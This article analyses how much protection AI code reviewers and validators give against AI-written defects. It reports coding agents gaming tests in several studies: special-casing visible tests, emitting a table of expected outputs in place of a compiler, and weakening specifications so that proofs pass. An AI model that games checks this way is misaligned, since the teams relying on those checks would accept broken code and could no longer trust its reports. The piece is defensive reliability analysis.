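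Cheating rates should be far lower in everyday work, because most tasks can be solved honestly. But OpenAI's audits found that some real tests are wrong, and a pipeline that retries until everything passes puts an agent facing a wrong test under the same pressure to cheat. An AI reviewer offers only partial protection. When Zhong and colleagues had language models check the records of these runs for cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

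In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that did have a solution. The agents had to build 30 complete systems, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests covered each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, for instance, separate visible tests covered joining tables and grouping results, and a hidden test required both in one query.

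Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates averaged 43 to 48 percentage points. Gaps grew with the size of the system, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

In the most extreme case, Codex had to build a compiler. An early version was a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version was only a table of the expected outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it chose the table over the compiler.

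Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but that term is too broad, because combining features is harder and an agent may simply have failed at it. Either way, a team that relies on the visible tests would accept faulty code.

### When AI also writes the specification

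Requiring a proof that the code meets its specification removes most of the room for wrong code to pass, because a proof checker hardly ever accepts an invalid proof. But if the agent also writes the specification, it can get wrong code accepted by making the specification too weak to rule out the error.

Suppose an agent has to write a function that transfers money from account *a* to account *b*. It specifies that no money may appear or vanish. With *a*′ and *b*′ for the balances afterwards, the condition is

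*a*′ + *b*′ = *a* + *b*.

The agent's proof that the function meets the condition is valid, but a function that does nothing would also meet it, as would one that takes the money from the wrong account. A specification that applies only when the amount is both above 100 and below 50 is even weaker. It never applies, so any program meets it.

Retrying makes wrong code more likely to pass. When a proof fails, the agent can correct the code, look for a better proof or weaken the specification. Weakening the specification is often the least work, and the proof checker accepts the result all the same. Because the loop keeps whatever passes, this can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone.

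People also write specifications that miss the intent. If we treat tests as specifications by example, OpenAI's first audit gives a rate for this. It found tests that demanded too much in about 75 of the 138 problems it examined, which is at least 15% of the whole benchmark. Three software engineers had already reviewed every problem independently to remove such faults, cutting the set from 1,699 problems to 500. Human review of specifications evidently helps, but it misses many faults even when reviewers know what to look for.

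Livshits describes ARC, a system in which AI writes the specification. Language models turn written policies into logic, with optional help from people, and ARC then checks whether a given statement agrees with the policy. To guard against mistranslation, it can translate the same text several times and compare the results. Its developers report soundness above 99%, meaning that it very rarely accepts a statement it should reject. This is encouraging for short statements about a policy, but specifications for whole programs are longer, so more can be left out of them. Comparing translations also can't reveal a phrase that the model mistranslates the same way each time.

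Like Astrogator, ARC leaves a significant share of cases for a person to settle, and Livshits considers that person the weakest link.

Concrete examples are easier to judge than formulas. Suppose the accounts hold 100 and 50 euros, and the customer transfers 30. A good specification accepts the result (70, 80) and rejects (100, 50) and (130, 20). The condition on the total accepts all three, so it is too weak. The condition

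*a*′ = *a* − 30 ∧ *b*′ = *b* + 30

accepts only the first. Anyone who understands bank transfers can supply such examples without reading logic. The method that Yu and colleagues used on tests should work here as well: a model writes plausible wrong functions, and a tool finds out whether any of them satisfies the specification, as the wrong refund formula satisfied the rule that a refund never exceeds the price.

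It also helps if someone other than the code's author writes the specification, as at Darlington. With AI, a separate session could write it from the task description alone, before the coding agent starts. If the description is ambiguous, though, both sessions may misread it in the same way, so someone has to ask the user what they meant.

### Why a refused route is different

A railway's route-setting program also sends requests to a checker, the interlocking, which may reject them. But the program takes each request from the timetable. If the interlocking rejects a request, the program waits or sends the same request again, and the result changes only when the state of the track changes. It doesn't try different routes until the interlocking grants one, and nobody trained it by rewarding it for granted requests.

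A coding agent varies its attempts, and its developers may well have trained it to pass tests. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

If a route-setting program tried routes at random until the interlocking granted one, trains would end up in the wrong towns, because the interlocking doesn't check destinations. They still wouldn't collide, provided the interlocking and its data were correct, since *e* is then zero for collisions. Retrying is dangerous only where the check has gaps, and a railway can nearly eliminate gaps for its few critical properties.

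Interlockings sometimes have gaps, such as a section missing from a table. Ordinary traffic may not hit one for years, and the fault on the Tsuen Wan line went unnoticed for 20 months. A program that tried routes at random would find such a gap much sooner, and one that learned from refusals would find it sooner still. An interlocking's good record therefore depends partly on nothing searching for its mistakes. Similarly, a test suite that has worked well for years on human-written changes may do worse against an agent that retries. This also affects any estimate of how reliable the two layers are together.

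### Do hidden tests and stronger specifications close the gap?

The data partly support the objection that these faults come from weak, visible tests, which a team can hide and improve.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but it also made the agents worse at the ordinary, solvable versions because they lost useful feedback. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored that performance, though they could still special-case the test inputs. Hidden tests can also miss wrong code. SWE-bench Verified hides its tests, and a fifth of the solutions that passed them failed stronger tests.

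Hiding a test also stops being useful if the agent can retry against it. Even if the agent sees only "fail", it can submit something else, and each retry gives wrong code another chance to pass. A team can avoid this by keeping some tests for a single run after the agent has finished, and by sending any failure to a person.

Stronger checks help on security patches. On PatchBench, adding related crashing inputs reduced the share of wrong patches that passed from 93% to 55% for Codex and from 95% to 44% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Comparing the program's behaviour with a reference repair caught the rest, by definition, but a team with a new bug has no reference repair.

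The results on whole systems were mixed. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, up to about the difficulty of the hidden tests. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database, grew by 25 points for the compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks. Better tests helped when the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to. When the work was too hard, the agent had more tests to pass but was no better able to pass them properly.

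Stricter tests can also reject more correct code, as they did in both of OpenAI's audits. When an agent revises its code until the tests pass, a wrong rejection pushes it towards code that passes the faulty test.

According to the formula, raising *c* would also help. Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench and solved more of PatchBench. A team can also raise *c* by giving agents smaller, clearer tasks, since large tasks produced the worst gaps.

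Letting the agent give up can also keep wrong code from passing. Zhong and colleagues told agents that they could stop and ask for a person if they found an error in the task. GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with little loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Stricter task wording had cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on the puzzles, but it lowered the rate only from 66% to 54% on these more realistic problems.

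## How much reliability the two layers give together

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 40% of defective changes and a validator misses 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share that gets past both, 4%, only if the misses are independent, meaning that a defect the reviewer missed is no more likely than any other to get past the validator. Software engineers once made the same assumption about programs written by different people, and an experiment showed that it was wrong.

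### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program. The computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote, so that correct versions can outvote a faulty one. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, instructed not to discuss the work, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

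Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If programs with those failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some students had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, they calculated the angle at one of the points and tested whether it was zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times. It made another fail 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

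This was one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. But Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to coding agents and got a similar result. Five coding tools wrote the 48 versions in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many versions calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes smaller.

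Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad version, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all failures, and any two good versions could outvote it. Voting couldn't remove mistakes that the versions shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### Why hard cases are hard for everyone

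Eckhardt and Lee developed the standard theory of such coincident errors in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). The theory's main idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, is that inputs differ in difficulty. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. If θ is larger for some inputs than for others, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too.

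The same reasoning works for reviewers. Suppose half of all defects are easy and a reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and it misses 70%. Overall it misses 40%. A second, equally good reviewer works entirely separately. Both miss an easy defect 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and a hard one 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so on average both miss 25% of defects. Multiplying the overall rates would give only 16%. The difference is the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty varies:

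*P*(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

Two checks that work in different ways can do better, because one may catch defects that the other tends to miss. If the second check misses 70% of the first group and 10% of the second, only 7% of defects get past both checks. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs developed by different methods and shows that such diversity can reduce joint failures. In general, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which is positive when the two checks tend to miss the same cases and negative when each tends to catch the cases the other misses.

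A team seldom knows the covariance. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) quote a statistician's advice, "Do not multiply lightly," and say they know of no way to establish with high confidence that the covariance is negative in a particular system.

For language models acting as judges, it is probably positive. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. With a standard formula for the effective number of independent judges, this gives

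10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. Adding more AI reviewers therefore soon stops helping much.

### Multiplying by the chance of a flaw

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is allowed. Their system has two channels, A and B, and either can put it into a safe state. A is complex and almost certainly has faults, so engineers can claim only that it rarely fails. B is simple enough that it may have no dangerous fault at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "perfect", meaning that it will never fail dangerously however long it is in use. Since nobody can be certain of this, they work with the probability that B is imperfect. (Rushby's co-author had met the problem at Sizewell B, with its software-based and hard-wired protection systems.)

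A *demand* is an occasion when the system has to act. On any demand, there are three possibilities:

- A works, so the system is safe.
- A fails and B is perfect, so the system is safe.
- A fails and B is imperfect. B may still work this time, but the calculation assumes that it fails.

The system can therefore fail only in the last case:

*P*(system fails) ≤ *P*(A fails) × *P*(B is imperfect).

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether A fails depends on the demand, while whether B is imperfect depends on how its engineers built it and is the same for every demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, compare this to drawing from two urns, one holding all the demands that could arise and the other holding all the programs that B's development process could have produced. Drawing a hard demand from the first urn doesn't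 change which program came out of the second.

A hard demand could still make an imperfect B more likely to fail, which invalidates the ordinary calculation. This possibility doesn't affect the bound, because the bound already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

In practice nobody knows either probability exactly, and this can bring dependence back. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor has reason to suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put such common causes into a separate probability, *C*, and assume that both channels fail whenever one occurs:

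*P*(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*(A fails) × *P*(B is imperfect).

Their example uses 0.00001 for *C*, 0.001 for A's failures and 0.01 for the chance that B is imperfect:

0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002.

So the system fails on at most about one demand in 50,000, while A alone fails on one in 1,000. Half of the remaining risk comes from *C*. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with a B that is ten times less likely to be imperfect, and the result falls only from about 0.00002 to 0.000011. No improvement to B can bring it below 0.00001, the value of *C*. Littlewood and Rushby chose that value because British nuclear assessors don't accept claims of a lower probability for common causes.

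### How far to trust the bound

The figures for A and B come from different kinds of evidence. Random tests that match real use can show that A fails on fewer than about one demand in 10,000. For B, an assessor considers how simple it is, whether someone has proved it correct and whether the specification in that proof is right. A single dangerous failure in B's final tests refutes the claim that B is perfect, and the engineers then have to replace it.

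Putting all the dependence into *C* is a judgement, and Littlewood and Povyakalo looked for bounds that don't need that judgement. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and 95% confident that the chance of B being imperfect is below 0.01. From these beliefs alone, the best guaranteed bound on the system's failure probability is about 0.05, because both 5% doubts could be justified at once, and then A could always fail and B could be certain to be imperfect. If the assessor can also rule out values above 0.001 for A and 0.1 for B, the bound drops to 0.00001, so the values an assessor can rule out completely may matter more than their best estimates.

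Zhao and colleagues address a different weakness, that successful tests can't distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails extremely rarely. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an unlimited number of successful tests doesn't increase confidence that the channel is perfect. They therefore require only "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so low that B will probably never fail in its lifetime. If a reactor needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years, a failure probability of 0.0001 per demand gives about a 99% chance of no failures.

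Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, warns against using these cautious assumptions to learn from experience. If an imperfect B always fails when A does, a single demand on which A fails and B works would count as proof that B is perfect. The calculation would then predict, from one success, that the system will never fail. In a code pipeline, this would mean declaring the validator flawless the first time it caught a defect that the reviewer had missed. The bound is useful for choosing a design, but a team should update its estimate using counts of what each layer misses.

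### The Airbus that could not reach its own fuel

Even a perfect B protects only against violations of the properties it checks. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two of its four engines. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the tanks feeding those engines were empty and the tanks feeding the other two engines were very low, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

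Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between the aircraft's tanks. They compared their condition, and the healthier one was meant to send commands to the pumps. Both had known faults that still allowed the aircraft to fly. The one rated healthier produced correct commands but had a fault that kept it from sending them.

An independent device also measured the fuel and raised an alarm when the level was low. But the aircraft's warning computer passed on that alarm only if both fuel computers had failed, probably because the fuel computers had more sensors and the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. As a result, the crew got no warning from the device even though it worked. The investigators recommended that its alarm should always be able to trigger a warning to the crew.

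Littlewood and Rushby argue that checking each component against its own requirements would have helped little, because critical software usually meets its requirements and the mistakes are often in the requirements. They suggest monitoring a property of the whole aircraft, such as whether the fuel is correctly distributed among the tanks. This check would have revealed the problem early in the flight, whichever component had caused it.

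For the shop's payment code, the equivalent of a component requirement is that the retry function resends a request after a lost connection. The agent's code does this correctly, but the customer still pays twice. A property of the whole system is that no order has more than one completed charge. A validator that checks this property rejects the change whether the fault is in the retry function, the payment provider's interface or how they work together.

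### What gets past both layers of a code pipeline

In a code pipeline, the AI reviewer is channel A, the validator is channel B and each defective change is a demand. The numbers below are only illustrative, though the reviewer's miss rate is within the range that recent studies have measured. Suppose that

- 10% of changes are defective;
- the reviewer misses 40% of the defects;
- half of all defects violate the property that the validator checks;
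- the validator has a flaw with probability 0.01, and a flawed validator catches nothing that the reviewer misses.

Out of 10,000 changes, 1,000 are defective and the reviewer misses 400. Of these, 200 violate the property that the validator checks. A sound validator stops all 200, but the 1% chance that it is flawed adds an average of 2 escaped defects. The validator can't express the other 200 defects, so they all get through. On average, 202 defects escape, or about 2.0% of all changes.

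| Assumptions | Escaped defects per 10,000 changes | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 400 | 4.0% |
| Reviewer and validator | 202 | 2.0% |
| Reviewer and perfect validator | 200 | 2.0% |
| Reviewer misses 60% of defects outside the property and 20% inside | 301 | 3.0% |
| Reviewer misses 20% outside the property and 60% inside | 103 | 1.0% |
| 5% of defects come from a misunderstanding that defeats both layers | 242 | 2.4% |

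The validator halves the number of escaped defects, but making it perfect would prevent only two more. B is certainly imperfect for defects outside the property it checks, so the probability in the formula is 1 and the bound is no better than for A alone. Extending the property to cover three-quarters of all defects would help far more, reducing the number of escaped defects to 103. A reviewer that missed 20% of defects instead of 40% would reduce it to 101.

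The average of 2 is also a little misleading, because a particular team has one validator, which either has the flaw or doesn't. There is a 99% chance that none of the 200 defects get through and, on the pessimistic assumption, a 1% chance that all of them do. Running the same validator more often won't reveal the flaw.

The 3.0% and 1.0% rows have the same overall miss rate as the basic case. They differ only in whether the reviewer and the validator are good at finding the same defects. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) describes small experiments comparing AI reviews with tests written from a precise rule, using bugs planted in short functions. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as an incorrect leap-year rule, every time, though an ordinary test suite would probably catch those too. But in all 20 attempts, four AI reviewers missed a violation of a medical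 coding rule against listing the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis. A test written from that rule caught the violation.

Zietsman wrote the tests to find known bugs, so their perfect score means little. The reviewers' misses are more informative, and suggest that a validator limited to well-known programming errors mostly repeats the reviewer's work, as in the 3.0% row. One that contains the organisation's own rules is more likely to catch what the reviewer misses, as in the 1.0% row.

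However good a validator is, it can't catch some defects from the code alone. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that a guard must make the same decision in any two situations that look the same to it. Suppose a change shortens the period for returning goods from 30 days to 14. The code is the same whether the shop chose this or the agent misread the task, so a validator that checks only the code must accept the change in both cases or reject it in both. To tell the cases apart, it needs another input, such as a record of the shop's policy that the agent can't edit.

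### When the calculation applies

Each layer must be able to stop a change on its own. If nobody has to act on the reviewer's comments, all 500 defects outside the validator's property get through, plus an average of 5 inside it, and escaped defects rise from 2.0% to about 5.1% of all changes. If the pipeline blocks a change only when both layers reject it, it stops only the 500 × 0.6 × 0.99 = 297 defects that both catch. The other 703 of the 1,000 defects get through, or 7.0% of all changes, which is worse than using the reviewer alone. The A340's warning computer applied the same rule to the fuel alarm, which counted only if other equipment had failed as well.

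The validator must also check the code. If it checks only the format of the reviewer's report, it cannot catch any defect in the code, and the result stays at 4.0%.

Finally, B has to be simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect. A small proof checker with a short, well-understood property may qualify. A typical test suite does not, because it leaves some inputs untested. It is a second complex channel, and its misses may be correlated with the reviewer's, as the failures of Knight and Leveson's programs were with each other.

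A team in this position can measure the joint miss rate directly by running both layers on a few hundred past defects and counting how many get past both. Popov recommends recording each channel's result separately rather than only whether the system succeeded, because the combined result can't show how far the failures coincide. In a pipeline, this means letting both the tests and the reviewer finish, even after one has rejected a change. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the sample leaves out undiscovered defects and because retries let more wrong code through.

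### Good changes that the pipeline rejects

When either layer can stop a change, either can also stop a good one. Littlewood and Rushby count this as a failure too, and include both kinds in a single measure of risk. In simplified form, it is

risk = (rate of demands) × (chance that both layers fail) × (cost of a missed danger) + (rate of false alarms) × (cost of a false alarm).

A nuclear plant rarely needs its shutdown system, which keeps the first part small. But false alarms can happen at any time, so they aren't necessarily rare.

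Most code changes are not defective, so false rejections add up quickly. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the 9,000 good changes, and the validator wrongly rejects 2% of the rest, perhaps because some tests occasionally fail on correct code. That makes 900 + 162 = 1,062 false rejections. The two layers also correctly reject 798 defective changes. So 57% of all rejections are wrong, even though each layer accepts at least 90% of the good changes it checks.

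A false rejection can also create a defect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* warns that longer prompts can lead a model to justify a wrong decision with a persuasive explanation. A coding agent that receives such an explanation may break code that was correct.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified. The designers had chosen a poor indicator of a fault and attached a dangerous response to it.

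Rejecting a code change is normally much less dangerous, but a security fix is an exception. If attackers have a 2% chance of exploiting a hole each day, a false rejection that delays the repair by three days creates almost a 6% chance of a break-in. A team can decide in advance on another safe state, such as switching off the vulnerable feature until the repair passes. It can also run only a short set of essential checks, finishing within minutes, before an emergency merge and run the slower ones straight after.

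### Pressure to waive the check

Developers who see that more than half of all rejections are wrong will want a way to waive them. Suppose they waive one rejection in ten and are no better than chance at telling the wrong ones from the right ones. They let through about 80 of the 798 defective changes that the pipeline had stopped, and the share of escaped defects rises from 2.0% to 2.8%. If they waive one in four, it rises to 4.0%, the same as without the validator.

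In the same example, a flaw in the validator added only 2 escaped defects per 10,000 changes, so careless waivers can do far more damage than faults in the validator. A team that has spent months proving its validator correct may lose the benefit if developers can merge changes the validator has rejected.

Forbidding waivers isn't realistic, because sometimes the check is wrong and the change is urgent. But a waiver should apply to one check on one change, and whoever grants it should have to record what the check got wrong. If the same reason keeps appearing, the team should repair the check. The designers of the A340's warning system probably had a good reason to distrust the low-fuel alarm, but they responded by ignoring it permanently in almost all circumstances. A coding team does the same when it marks an unreliable test as optional and never returns to it.
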